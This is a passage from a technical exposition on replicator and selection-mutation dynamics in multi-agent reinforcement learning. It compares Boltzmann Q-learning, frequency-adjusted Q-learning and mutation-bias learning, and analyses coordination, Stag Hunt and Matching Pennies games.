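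*Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning* (Galstyan, 2009) extends the equation to agents that choose from a continuous range, such as bidders in an auction. The resting policy is again a Boltzmann distribution, now a curve over the possible bids. Galstyan also notes that the entropy term has no direct analogue in population biology, so the name "mutation" needs some care.

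### The role of forgetting

Sato and Crutchfield's learner instead adds each reward in full to a memory of what the chosen action has earned, and all the memories decay at a constant rate. A separate setting, the sensitivity, determines how strongly the memories affect the learner's choices.

In Sato and Crutchfield's version of the equation, the sensitivity multiplies the selection term and the decay rate multiplies the entropy term. Dividing by the sensitivity gives Kianercy and Galstyan's form, with a temperature equal to the decay rate divided by the sensitivity. Sato and Crutchfield therefore interpret the entropy term as the effect of memory loss. If memory is perfect, the decay rate is zero and only the replicator equation remains, even though the agent still picks actions with the Boltzmann formula.

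Boltzmann exploration produces a lasting entropy term only when combined with some forgetting. A learner with perfect memory adds up its rewards, so the totals for good and bad actions grow further apart and Boltzmann choice becomes steadily more decisive. Such a learner is using multiplicative weights, which follows the replicator equation. A Q-learner's estimates are running averages, so the differences between them stay within the range of the rewards and the policy stays mixed.

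*Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) models players who lose a fraction λ of their memory at each step. In the noise-free version, each player raises the probability of each action to the power 1 − λ, multiplies it by the exponential of the action's scaled payoff, and rescales the results to add up to one. If two actions have equal payoffs and λ is 0.1, one step changes the policy (0.9, 0.1) to about (0.88, 0.12), and further steps bring the two probabilities steadily closer to one half. Without forgetting (λ = 0), they would stay at 0.9 and 0.1.

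### Why ordinary Q-learning follows a different path

In practice, a Q-learner updates only the estimate of the action it has just taken. It takes action i with probability xᵢ, so in the small-step limit the estimate moves at this speed:

dQᵢ/dt = α xᵢ (fᵢ − Qᵢ)

The extra factor xᵢ slows updates to the estimates of rare actions. As a result, ordinary Q-learning does not in general follow the selection-mutation equation, although the literature had presented the equation as a model of Q-learning. Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls pointed out this mismatch in 2010.

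Abdallah and Kaisers (2016), in *Addressing Environment Non-Stationarity by Repeating Q-learning Updates*, call the problem policy bias and illustrate it with two actions that earn rewards of −1 and 1. They kept the policy fixed for 1,000 steps and compared a Q-learner's estimates with those of an imaginary learner that updates both estimates at every step. With a learning rate of 0.01, the estimates were closest when the Q-learner took both actions equally often, and the error grew quickly as the policy became more uneven. Raising the learning rate to 0.02 or 0.04 did not remove the problem. At a rate of 0.01, an action taken 5% of the time would get about 50 updates in 1,000 steps, which would move its estimate only about 40% of the way to the correct value.

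The factor xᵢ changes more than the speed of learning. Substituting the new equation into the derivative of the Boltzmann formula gives:

(1/xᵢ) dxᵢ/dt = (α/T) [xᵢ (fᵢ − Qᵢ) − Σₖ xₖ² (fₖ − Qₖ)]

With ordinary updates, the way the policy changes depends on the estimates as well as on the current policy, unlike in the replicator equation. Adding the same amount c to every estimate leaves the current policy unchanged. With equal updates, this lowers every estimate's rate of change by αc, and the policy moves as before. With ordinary updates, it lowers the rate of change of Qᵢ by αcxᵢ, which is larger for common actions than for rare ones. Two Q-learners with the same policy, temperature and rewards can therefore change their policies in opposite directions.

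The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two identical learners each cooperate with probability 0.9 at a temperature of 0.5. With the payoffs used earlier, the expected reward is 2.7 for cooperating and 4.6 for defecting. The policy fixes the difference between the two estimates at 1.10, but not their level. The table shows how fast the probability of cooperating changes, per step and per unit of learning rate, for a low and a high pair of estimates.

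| Estimates for cooperating and defecting | Both estimates updated | Only the chosen action updated |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 and 0 | −0.54 | +0.18 |
| 5 and 3.90 | −0.54 | −0.39 |

With equal updates, both learners move towards defection, whatever their initial estimates. With ordinary updates and low initial estimates, they move towards cooperation, even though each would earn more by defecting. They cooperate 90% of the time, and each time the reward is higher than they expected, so the estimate for cooperating rises quickly. The estimate for defecting has further to rise but gets only a tenth of the updates. If the estimates start high, cooperating earns less than the learners expected, so its estimate falls quickly.

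A move in the wrong direction can take a long time to reverse. According to the averaged equations for ordinary updates, the learners with low estimates reach a cooperation probability of 0.99 before it starts to fall. With a learning rate of 0.01, it is still above 0.9 after 2,000 steps. For learners with equal updates, it falls below 0.5 after about 50 steps.

Kaisers and Tuyls simulated ordinary Q-learners and Q-learners with their proposed correction in the same game. Ordinary learners that started from the same policies took different paths depending on how high their initial estimates were. The corrected learners followed the paths that the selection-mutation equation predicts.

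Both kinds of updates have the same resting points as long as every action has a nonzero probability. The factor xᵢ slows an estimate, but the estimate still stops at the action's expected reward. In this example, learners of either kind are at rest when each cooperates about 10% of the time. With fixed rewards, an ordinary Q-learner also approaches the same Boltzmann distribution as a learner with equal updates. The free energy result describes where the ordinary learner ends up, but its free energy need not fall steadily along the way. The path matters more in games because each learner's policy affects what the others learn.

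### Frequency-adjusted Q-learning

The correction is to divide each update by the probability of the action that the learner took:

Qᵢ → Qᵢ + (α/xᵢ) (r − Qᵢ)

Dividing each update by xᵢ, the probability of taking the action, makes updates to rare actions larger. This offsets their lower frequency, so the expected change is α(fᵢ − Qᵢ) for every action. Kaisers and Tuyls called this frequency-adjusted Q-learning. Abdallah and Kaisers note that Leslie and Collins had already proposed an equivalent change in 2005, under the name Individual Q-learning.

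The exact correction fails when a probability is very small. With α = 0.01 and xᵢ = 0.001, the factor α/xᵢ is 10. An estimate of 0.5 that meets a reward of 0.8 would then jump to 3.5, far past the reward. The practical form therefore limits the step:

Qᵢ → Qᵢ + min(β/xᵢ, 1) α (r − Qᵢ)

The new setting β is a small positive number. The estimates of all actions with probability at least β move at the same average speed, proportional to αβ. Below β, the step is α, as in ordinary Q-learning. With β = 0.01, the estimate of an action with probability 0.001 moves at a tenth of the speed it would at probability 0.01 or more.

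Abdallah and Kaisers object that the correction stops working for the rarest actions, which need it most. A smaller β extends the range of policies in which the correction works, but slows learning throughout that range. The problem is more serious at low temperatures, because the learner can quickly give an action a probability below β, which seldom happens at high temperatures.

Abdallah and Kaisers propose repeating the update instead, so that an action taken with probability 0.1 gets the same update ten times. Using 1 − (1 − α)^(1/xᵢ) as the learning rate gives nearly the same result in one step. With α = 0.01, this rate is 0.096 for a probability of 0.1, close to the exact correction of 0.1. For a probability of 0.001 it is almost exactly 1, so the estimate moves to the latest reward without overshooting it. On average, the estimate then moves at only a tenth of the speed needed to update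 all actions equally. Repeating updates avoids the fixed threshold β, but it matches the equation only when the learning rate is small compared with the probability of every action.

Kianercy and Galstyan get equal updates another way, by averaging over sampled actions. The learner keeps its policy fixed for a while, records the average reward of each action, and then updates all the estimates together, with no step larger than α. This is slower, because the learner has to try every action at least once before it can update. An action with probability 0.01 takes 100 steps on average to appear, and a learner needs about 300 steps to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Sato and Crutchfield similarly assume that agents act many times between policy changes.

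### Which learners the equation describes

The equation requires equal average updates, but these do not guarantee that a single learner stays close to it. In frequency-adjusted Q-learning, the random variation in the updates grows as an action becomes rarer, because the same average change comes from fewer and larger steps. Low temperatures amplify the effect of each step on the action's probability. If α is 0.1, T is 0.05, and a rare action below the threshold earns a reward 1 higher than its estimate, a single update multiplies its probability relative to any other action's by about 7.4. Galstyan's simulations of Q-learners generally agreed with the equation, but lower temperatures required smaller learning rates.

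As Bauer and colleagues point out, Kaisers and Tuyls gave only an intuitive argument for the link between frequency-adjusted Q-learning and the equation. They did not prove a counterpart of Börgers and Sarin's theorem. Bauer and colleagues tested the algorithm on versions of rock-paper-scissors with three, five and nine actions, at a temperature of 0.05. With three actions, the learners approached the game's equilibrium. With five or nine, the runs split into groups and some stopped approaching the equilibrium.

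Bauer and colleagues' own version of Cross's rule, which adds additive mutation, approached the equilibrium in all three games. They had proved that its small-step limit is a replicator equation with the same kind of mutation. They acknowledge that frequency-adjusted Q-learning might work in the larger games with other settings. Their test measures distance from the equilibrium, so it does not directly show how far the learners strayed from the solution of the selection-mutation equation. It does show that an algorithm's good behaviour in a game with three actions is weak evidence that it will behave well in one with nine.

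The selection-mutation equation therefore describes Boltzmann Q-learning with equal updates, constant temperature and very small steps. Kianercy and Galstyan's batch learner meets these conditions if it samples every action often enough. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning meets them on average while every probability stays above β. Ordinary Q-learning comes close only when its policy is nearly uniform, because all its estimates then change at almost the same speed. With other policies, it has the same resting points as the equation but can approach them by a different path. If "equivalent" in Mintz and Fu's sentence means that the policy changes by the same equation, it applies to the version with equal updates, not to Q-learning in general.

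## How this mutation differs from biological mutation

In biology, a mutation is a copying error, in which a parent of one type has offspring of another. A Q-learner makes no copies, so its entropy term can be mutation only by analogy. In *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2018) show that the term acting alone raises a policy's entropy. They compare this entropy to the variety of a population, and so treat the term as a mutation process. But selection can also maintain variety when types do better the rarer they are, and the entropy term is closer to this kind of selection than to copying errors.

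### Three mutation terms

Biologists use the replicator-mutator equation for a population whose members sometimes have offspring of another type:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ fⱼ qⱼᵢ − xᵢ f̄

Here fⱼ is the birth rate of type j, and qⱼᵢ is the probability that the offspring of a type-j parent is of type i. The sum counts the births of type i from parents of every type. If offspring always have their parent's type, the equation reduces to the replicator equation. Bauer and colleagues cite Page and Nowak's *Unifying Evolutionary Dynamics* (2002) for this general form.

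The matrix of error rates can reflect that offspring usually resemble their parents. If the types are body sizes, for example, most errors lead to a slightly larger or smaller size. Galstyan contrasts the entropy term with an earlier model of this kind, in which mutation gradually spreads a strategy's share to neighbouring strategies, like diffusion.

Bauer and colleagues use a simpler equation with additive mutation:

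dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄) + M (cᵢ − xᵢ)

The target mix c is a fixed list of positive shares that add up to one. Members lose their type at rate M, the strength of mutation, and receive a new one at random from the target mix, whatever type they had before.

Additive mutation is a limiting case of the general equation. Suppose each birth has probability m of a copying error, and errors produce types in the mix c regardless of the parent. The mutation term is then m(cᵢ f̄ − xᵢ fᵢ). If all the birth rates are close to some number B, this term is close to mB(cᵢ − xᵢ), which is additive mutation with M = mB. Additive mutation therefore doesn't depend on which types are reproducing or how fast.

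The entropy term, −T xᵢ (ln xᵢ + H), differs from biological mutation because no type turns into another. The term is equivalent to adding a bonus of −T ln xᵢ to the reward of each action, so a rare type gains share only because its existing copies multiply faster. A biologist would call this selection in favour of rare types, which happens, for example, when predators learn to look for the most common kind of prey.

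### An absent strategy

The difference matters most for a strategy whose share is exactly zero. Under additive mutation, its share grows at the positive rate Mcᵢ. In the general equation, the strategy appears if some type already present can produce it by error. If it can arise only through an intermediate type, that type has to appear first.

The entropy term does not introduce a strategy that is absent. For a rare strategy, the term's largest part is −T xᵢ ln xᵢ, which goes to zero as xᵢ does, even though −ln xᵢ grows without limit. If xᵢ is written as e⁻ˢ, then −xᵢ ln xᵢ becomes s·e⁻ˢ, and e⁻ˢ shrinks faster than s grows.

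To compare additive mutation with the entropy term, we can write it as a bonus, Mcᵢ/xᵢ. Suppose there are two actions, the target is even, and M and T are both 0.5. An action with a probability of one in a million then gets an entropy bonus of 6.9. Multiplied by the action's probability, this bonus adds only about seven millionths to that probability per unit of time. The additive bonus is 250,000, so it adds 0.25 per unit of time, and this amount is the same however rare the action is.

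The next table shows how long the better of two actions takes to reach a probability of one half. It uses the same settings, and the two actions' rewards differ by 1.

| Starting probability | Replicator equation | With the entropy term | With additive mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 13.8 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| One in a trillion | 27.6 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| Zero | never | never | 1.7 |

The entropy term quickly raises the probability of extremely rare actions, and making an action a million times rarer adds only 1.3 units of time to its recovery. But the term is multiplied by the action's current probability, so it cannot bring back an action whose probability is exactly zero.

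A Boltzmann learner never reaches the case in the last row, because a probability of zero would require an infinite difference between two of its estimates. But an action can be so rare that it is effectively absent. At T = 0.05, the learner chooses an action whose estimate is 1 lower than the other's about once in 500 million choices.

### How far each keeps a learner from the best action

Both kinds of mutation stop a learner from settling entirely on the best action. For two actions whose rewards differ by 1 and an even target, the better action's probability x under additive mutation comes to rest where:

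x(1 − x) + M(½ − x) = 0

With M = 0.5, the solution is 0.81. With the entropy term and T = 0.5, the resting probability is 0.88, as in the previous section. These figures are close, but they separate quickly as M and T get smaller.

| M or T | Better action, additive mutation | Better action, entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.99995 |
| 0.05 | 0.976 | 0.999999998 |

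When additive mutation is weak, the worse action keeps a probability of about Mcᵢ divided by the difference in reward. This matches what biologists call mutation-selection balance. In a population where each individual carries one copy of each gene, a harmful variant persists at a frequency close to the mutation rate divided by the reduction in fitness it causes. The entropy term differs from biological mutation in this respect, because it gives the worse action a probability that falls exponentially with the difference in reward.

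The entropy term always pulls towards the uniform policy, while additive mutation pulls towards whatever mix c contains. Galstyan notes that if a game's Nash equilibrium is uniform, the entropy term does not move it at any temperature. The same is true of additive mutation when c is uniform.

Neither term can add a strategy to the list, because the number of types is fixed before the process starts. Even additive mutation can only introduce a type that already has an entry in c. A learner playing rock-paper-scissors, for example, will never come up with a fourth move. Biological mutation can produce a genotype that has never existed. The general equation also leaves this out, because its matrix lists every possible type in advance, and a full model of biological novelty would need a list that can grow.

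### A learner built from additive mutation

Bauer and colleagues turned the additive equation into a learning rule by adding mutation to Cross's rule. After taking action k and receiving the reward r, the learner changes its policy as follows:

xₖ → xₖ + α r (1 − xₖ) + α M (cₖ − xₖ)

xᵢ → xᵢ − α r xᵢ + α M (cᵢ − xᵢ), for every other action i

In the earlier example, a Cross learner with α = 0.1 and the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) received 0.8 for its third action and moved to (0.46, 0.276, 0.264). With M = 0.5 and an even target, the new policy is about (0.452, 0.278, 0.271). The learner needs only its own reward, and it keeps no estimates and does not observe the other players. Rewards can exceed 1 if they are not negative and the learning rate is small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1.

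Mutation also prevents the Cross learner from locking on to one action permanently. Even if a policy puts all its probability on one action, the next update gives every other action i a probability of αMcᵢ.

Bauer and colleagues prove three results about this learner. The first, the counterpart of Börgers and Sarin's theorem, is that the learner follows the additive equation in the limit of small steps. The proof uses Frank Norman's 1972 theorem on learning with small steps, which requires the average step to depend smoothly on the policy and the steps to stay bounded. Additive mutation easily satisfies both conditions because its term, αM(cᵢ − xᵢ), is not random and does not divide by a small probability.

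The next result covers unlimited time and assumes that the equation leads to the same resting point from every starting policy. For any region around that point, however small, a learner with a small enough fixed learning rate then enters the region with probability one, and returns to it infinitely often. This is because the equation leads from any policy to the region within some fixed time, and a learner with small steps follows it there with at least some fixed positive probability. A learner that misses gets another chance from wherever it has ended up, so the probability of missing forever is zero. The learner may not stay in the region, because chance can move it out again.

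The third result identifies games in which the equation does lead to a single resting point. These are called stable games, and they satisfy the following condition for any two combinations of policies x and y, with the sum running over all the actions of all the players:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ) (fᵢ(y) − fᵢ(x)) ≤ 0

In some games, when players shift from policy x to policy y, the actions they move towards do not, on balance, gain payoff relative to the ones they leave. Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, meet this condition with a net relative gain of exactly zero. The additive bonus Mcᵢ/xᵢ shrinks as an action becomes more common, so with the bonus included, the actions players move towards lose payoff on balance. This guarantees that policies converge to a single resting point from any start.

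This resting point is generally not a Nash equilibrium, but it is close to one when M is small. Setting the additive equation to zero gives the advantage of each action at rest:

fᵢ − f̄ = M (1 − cᵢ/xᵢ)

Since cᵢ/xᵢ is positive, no player could gain as much as M by switching to another action. The corresponding bound for the entropy term is T ln n, where n is the number of actions, so it loosens as n grows.

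### Why two learners can settle at a mixed equilibrium

Many games have only a mixed equilibrium, in which players choose at random between actions. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both show heads half the time.

The replicator equation for two populations never settles there. Let x and y be the probabilities of heads for the player who wants a match and for the opponent, with a payoff of 1 for winning and −1 for losing:

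dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2)

dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(4x − 2)

How much each player gains by choosing heads depends only on what the other player does. If x drifts from one half, the first player's own payoffs do not bring it back. The drift changes only the opponent's incentives, and the opponent's response then pushes the first player further around the equilibrium. If u and v are small deviations of x and y from one half, the equations become du/dt = v and dv/dt = −u. The squared distance u² + v² stays constant, so the players circle the equilibrium without getting closer.

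Ritzberger and Weibull proved in 1995 that this problem is general. With several populations, the replicator equation has no resting point that mixes all actions and attracts every nearby policy. Suitably rescaling the speed of the motion makes the flow preserve volume, so a cloud of starting points cannot shrink to a single point. A single population can settle at a mixture because a type that becomes common meets its own kind more often, which may lower its fitness.

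Additive mutation adds a term to each player's equation that depends on that player's own policy. With an even target, the equations become du/dt = v − Mu and dv/dt = −u − Mv, and the distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to exp(−Mt). At M = 0.05, each lap brings the players about 27% closer to the equilibrium. Near this equilibrium, where the policies are even, the entropy term has the same effect with T in place of M, although the two kinds of mutation differ greatly for rare actions.

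Random Cross learners do worse than circle. Nothing corrects their chance deviations, and they eventually drift to policies near certainty.

### Experiments against other learners

Bauer and colleagues compared their learner with frequency-adjusted Q-learning and with WoLF-PHC, short for "win or learn fast policy hill-climbing". WoLF-PHC tracks estimated action values and its average past policy. It moves its current policy towards the action with the highest estimated value, in small steps when it is doing better than the average policy would and in larger steps when it is doing worse. They also tested a Boltzmann variant of their own learner, which adds the mutation bonus to the rewards used to update its estimates. They have no proof that this variant converges.

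The Prisoner's Dilemma was easy for all four learners, because mutual defection attracts nearby policies even without mutation. With M = 0.05 and an even target, each player cooperates about 2.4% of the time under the additive equation.

At the equilibrium of a lopsided version of matching pennies, one player chooses the first action about 30% of the time and the other about 70%. All four learners approached this equilibrium from ten starting points. The simple mutation-bias learner was the slowest, taking about 500,000 steps. WoLF-PHC was 1.2 times as fast, frequency-adjusted Q-learning 1.45 times, and the Boltzmann variant twice as fast.

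The ranking changed in versions of rock-paper-scissors with more actions. The table adds WoLF-PHC and the Boltzmann variant to the results in the previous section.

| Learner | 3 actions | 5 actions | 9 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation-bias learning | approached equilibrium | approached equilibrium | approached equilibrium |
| Its Boltzmann variant | approached equilibrium | approached equilibrium | some runs failed |
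| WoLF-PHC | approached equilibrium | approached equilibrium | stuck near the boundary |
| Frequency-adjusted Q-learning | approached equilibrium | some runs failed | some runs failed |

Mutation-bias learning took about 700,000 steps with three actions, 750,000 with five and 900,000 with nine, so larger games slowed it only moderately. The Boltzmann variant failed even though it uses the same mutation and an informal derivation, like the one behind frequency-adjusted Q-learning, suggests that it should follow the same equation. Bauer and colleagues suspect that it failed because its steps are too variable.

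*Mutation-Bias Learning in Games* (Bauer, Alonso and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that in matching pennies with M = 1/40, the Boltzmann variant's policy fluctuated around its resting point five to ten times as much as the simple learner's. With weak exploration, one run of frequency-adjusted Q-learning got trapped near the boundary. The cap on its step size may explain this, because the strong push away from the boundary disappears once an action's probability falls below the threshold β.

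The comparison does not isolate the effect of the kind of mutation, because the learning rates also differed. In the two-action games, the rate was 0.0001 for mutation-bias learning and 0.005 for frequency-adjusted Q-learning. These rates are not directly comparable, because mutation-bias learning changes action probabilities directly, while frequency-adjusted Q-learning changes value estimates, which a temperature of 0.05 then magnifies twentyfold. Even so, some of mutation-bias learning's reliability may come from its small steps.

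All four learners failed in a three-player version of matching pennies, where the first player wins by matching the second, the second by matching the third, and the third by differing from the first. They appeared to end up in a repeating cycle. For mutation-bias learning, the equation predicts this failure. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a calculation like the one for two players shows that small deviations from the equilibrium grow unless M is above 0.5, and Bauer and colleagues used 0.05. Lowering the learning rate would not help, because the learner would only follow the equation more closely.

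Raising M speeds up convergence but moves the resting point further from the Nash equilibrium. Bauer and colleagues suggest starting with strong mutation and gradually reducing it, but they have not tested this.

### Mutation in algorithms for zero-sum games

Kenshi Abe and colleagues used the same additive equation to fix a problem with the multiplicative weights method. When two players use that method in a zero-sum game, their policies averaged over time approach a Nash equilibrium, but their current policies can keep cycling. Averaging takes extra memory in large games and introduces errors when a neural network represents the policy. A method whose current policy converges avoids both problems.

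Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki (2022), in *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games*, add M(cᵢ − xᵢ)/xᵢ to each action's payoff before updating the policy. They prove that this rule becomes exactly the additive equation in continuous time, and that it approaches a single resting point exponentially fast in any two-player zero-sum game. At that point, the most the two players could gain by switching strategies adds up to at most 2M.

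This proof assumes that players know the expected payoff of every action. There is no proof for players who see only their own rewards, but in simulations of that case, using a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, the method still settled near its resting point. Multiplicative weights and an "optimistic" variant designed to prevent cycling did not.

*Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to updates made in separate steps and to noisy payoffs. If payoffs are exact and the constant learning rate is small enough, the policies approach the resting point exponentially fast. They also converge to it with probability one when payoffs are noisy, provided the noise meets mild conditions.

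To reach an exact Nash equilibrium, both versions of the method regularly replace the target mix with the learner's current policy. Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki did this every 4,000 rounds in their rock-paper-scissors simulations. If the policy stops changing at its target, cᵢ equals xᵢ and the formula for the advantage at rest gives zero for every action, so no player can gain by switching. Abe and colleagues prove that repeated replacement leads to such a point with either exact or noisy payoffs. The analogy with biology is weaker here, because the "mutants" come from a copy of the learner's earlier policy.

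Bauer and colleagues object that these proofs cover too few games. In zero-sum and stable games, all the Nash equilibria form one connected set, so the proofs exclude games with several separate equilibria, such as one where two drivers each choose a side of the road. They also object that the proofs assume players know expected payoffs exactly or with limited noise. In Abe and colleagues' noisy setting, each player still receives a payoff estimate for every action in every round, whereas a reinforcement learner receives only the reward for the action it took.

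Both objections are fair, but the guarantees also differ in strength. Bauer and colleagues' small-step result holds for any finite game and for learners that see only their own rewards. For the long run, they prove only that such a learner keeps returning to the neighbourhood of an equilibrium. They prove this for stable games and others in which the additive equation has a single attracting point. Abe and colleagues prove that the policies converge and, with a changing target, that they reach an exact equilibrium, but their players need much more information.

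## Several learners as interacting populations

When two agents learn at the same time, each is a separate population, and the fitness of its actions changes whenever the other agent learns. Biologists call this coevolution. Plants and the insects that eat them coevolve because a new trait in either, such as a plant defence, changes which members of the other do well.

Coevolution involves several populations but only one level of selection, which acts on the actions inside each agent. The equations include no copying or removal of agents and no competition between groups of agents. Multi-level selection would need at least one of these.

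### The coupled equations

Let xᵢ be the probability that the first agent takes action i, and yᵢ the same for the second agent. The first agent's expected reward for action i is fᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ yⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is its payoff from i when the other agent takes j. The second agent's expected reward is hᵢ = Σⱼ bᵢⱼ xⱼ. For two Q-learners with equal updates, Kianercy and Galstyan obtain one selection-mutation equation for each agent:

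dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [fᵢ − f̄ − T₁ (ln xᵢ + H(x))]

dyᵢ/dt = yᵢ [hᵢ − h̄ − T₂ (ln yᵢ + H(y))]

The temperatures T₁ and T₂ can differ, and H is the entropy of each policy. When both temperatures are zero, these are the replicator equations for two populations.

If each agent has only two actions, one number describes each policy. Let x and y now be the probabilities of the first action, and let u = ln(x/(1 − x)) and v = ln(y/(1 − y)) be their log-odds, which are zero for an even policy and grow without limit as a policy approaches certainty. The equations then become:

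du/dt = F(y) − T₁u

dv/dt = G(x) − T₂v

F(y) is the first agent's average gain from taking its first action instead of its second, and G(x) is the corresponding gain for the second agent. The table lists these gains for the games in this section.

| Game | First action | F(y) | G(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperate | −1 − y | −1 − x |
| Pure coordination | either one | 2y − 1 | 2x − 1 |
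| Stag Hunt | hunt stag | 2.5y − 1.5 | 2.5x − 1.5 |
| Matching Pennies | heads | 4y − 2 | 2 − 4x |

An agent's gain depends only on the other agent's policy. The agent's own policy enters the equation only through the entropy term, which pulls the log-odds back towards zero.

### Prisoner's Dilemma

With the payoffs used earlier, a cooperator earns 1 less than a defector if the other agent defects and 2 less if the other agent cooperates. Each agent's gain from cooperating is therefore always negative, and an agent that starts by choosing both actions equally often shifts towards defection until the entropy term balances the loss. At any temperature above zero, the game has exactly one rest point at which both agents use both actions, and learning leads there from any pair of policies that use both actions. At this rest point, each agent cooperates 0.7% of the time at T = 0.2, 10% at T =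 0.5 and 23% at T = 1.

Simulated frequency-adjusted Q-learners follow these paths, while ordinary Q-learners can take long detours. The exploration formula also matters. Kianercy and Galstyan contrast their result with earlier work on epsilon-greedy learners, which never settled in this game from some starting points and kept switching between patterns of play.

### Pure coordination and the Stag Hunt

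In the pure coordination game, both agents earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If both have the same temperature T, their policies are equal at every rest point and satisfy:

2x − 1 = T ln(x/(1 − x))

The even policy, x = ½, is always a solution. To find out whether learners stay near it, suppose that u and v are small. Then y is close to ½ + v/4, so du/dt is about v/2 − Tu, and dv/dt is about u/2 − Tv. Adding the two gives:

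d(u + v)/dt = (½ − T)(u + v)

Below T = 0.5, a small shared preference for one action grows, because each agent's preference gives the other a reason to favour the same action. The game then has three rest points. At one, which is unstable, both agents choose evenly between the actions, and at each of the other two, both agents favour the same action. Above T = 0.5, exploration erases a shared preference faster than the agents can reinforce it. Only the even rest point remains at T = 0.5 or above. Kianercy and Galstyan's general condition for several rest points gives the same critical temperature.

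In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) use a version in which the hunters each earn 3 if both hunt the stag and 1.5 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter earns 0 and the other earns 2. Hunting the stag together is best for both, but hunting hares is safer. Against a partner who chooses at random, hunting hares earns 1.75 on average and hunting the stag earns 1.5.

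The table gives the probability of the first action at each rest point when both agents have the same temperature. When there are three rest points, the middle one is unstable and separates the starting policies that lead to the other two.

| Temperature | Pure coordination | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.007, 0.5, 0.993 | 0.0006, 0.65, 0.993 |
| 0.3 | 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.007, 0.70, 0.95 |
| 0.35 | 0.09, 0.5, 0.91 | 0.015, 0.77, 0.88 |
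| 0.4 | 0.14, 0.5, 0.86 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.064 |

In pure coordination, the rest points move smoothly towards the middle and merge there. In the Stag Hunt, the stag-hunting rest point meets the unstable one at a temperature of about 0.363, and both disappear. Just below that temperature, each agent hunts the stag 82% of the time, but at the only rest point left just above it, each does so 2% of the time. According to Kianercy and Galstyan, most coordination games have a sudden jump like this, and the merger is smooth only when neither equilibrium is safer than the other.

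### Lasting effects of temporary exploration

Reducing exploration does not undo this jump. Suppose two agents hunt the stag at a temperature near zero, and the temperature then slowly rises. At about 0.363, their policies shift towards hunting hares. When the temperature falls again, the stag-hunting rest point reappears, but by then both policies are on the hare-hunting side of the unstable rest point. The agents end up hunting hares and earning 1.5 each, although the rewards and temperature are the same as when they earned 3.

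Leonardos and Piliouras show that one agent's exploration is enough to cause this. If one hunter explores so much that it chooses almost at random, hares become the better choice for its partner. Once the partner has switched, the explorer also does better by hunting hares when it stops exploring.

Exploration can also help. In another of Leonardos and Piliouras's games, the agents earn 1 each in one equilibrium, and 1.5 and 1.8 in the other, which is also safer. A period of strong exploration moves them from the worse equilibrium to the better one. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that, for any number M, temporary exploration can divide every agent's long-run reward by at least M in one game and multiply it by at least M in another.

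The result is harder to predict when the agents disagree about which equilibrium is better. In the Battle of the Sexes, both want to choose the same action, but each prefers a different one. Leonardos and Piliouras kept the first agent's exploration schedule fixed and changed only the second agent's. The pair reached different equilibria depending on the second agent's schedule, so the final temperatures alone do not determine the outcome.

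They also tested a game with ten actions per agent and random payoffs. It was a potential game, meaning that a single function tracks how much any agent gains by switching actions. Without exploration, the replicator equation raises this function but can lead to a local peak. Adding each agent's entropy, multiplied by its temperature, gives a function that rises when agents explore. From 100 starting points, the policies first settled at different peaks. After both agents raised their exploration and lowered it again, all 100 runs ended at the highest peak.

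These experiments solved the equations numerically, without the noise from sampling actions. Random errors could push actual learners out of stag hunting before the temperature reaches its critical value. At T = 0.35, agents at the stag-hunting rest point hunt the stag 88% of the time, and if both fall below 77%, they end up hunting hares.

A researcher could find a sudden change of outcome by simulating the learners, but would have to guess which temperatures to try. With the equation, the researcher can calculate the critical temperature directly and see why lowering the temperature does not restore the earlier outcome.

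### Unequal exploration

Agents that explore at different rates can also settle far from any Nash equilibrium, even if the game has only one. Kianercy and Galstyan analyse one such game, whose gains can be written as F(y) = y + 0.1 and G(x) = x − 0.8. The first agent always prefers its first action, while the second prefers its own first action only if the first agent takes its first action more than 80% of the time. In the only Nash equilibrium, both always take their first action.

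Suppose the second agent hardly explores and the first has a temperature of 0.3. If the second agent takes its first action, the first agent gains 1.1 by choosing its own first action over its second. It does so 98% of the time, and both agents stay near the equilibrium. If the second agent takes its second action instead, that gain falls to 0.1 and the first agent takes its first action only 58% of the time. The second agent then has no reason to change, so this outcome is also stable.

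Both outcomes exist while the first agent's temperature is between about 0.07 and 0.79. Below this range, the first agent takes its better action reliably enough that the second agent follows. Above it, the first agent is too erratic for the second agent to follow in either case. According to the equation, learners in the second outcome would stay there however long they learned, though a researcher who saw this in a simulation might blame slow learning.

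### Matching Pennies and the effect of exploration on volume

The previous section showed that without exploration, two learners in Matching Pennies circle the equilibrium when they start close to it. The same is true from any starting point that uses both actions, because the replicator equation keeps this product constant:

x(1 − x) · y(1 − y)

If the first agent starts with a probability of 0.9 on heads and the second with 0.5, the product is 0.0225. The second agent wins by differing, so it moves towards tails. By the time its probability of heads has fallen to 0.1, the first agent's has fallen to 0.5. The policies then go through (0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), return to (0.9, 0.5), and repeat the loop forever.

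A more general property of the equations lies behind this. Imagine many pairs of agents that start with slightly different policies. Plotted by their log-odds u and v, they form a patch, and the area of the patch changes at a relative rate of:

∂(du/dt)/∂u + ∂(dv/dt)/∂v = −(T₁ + T₂)

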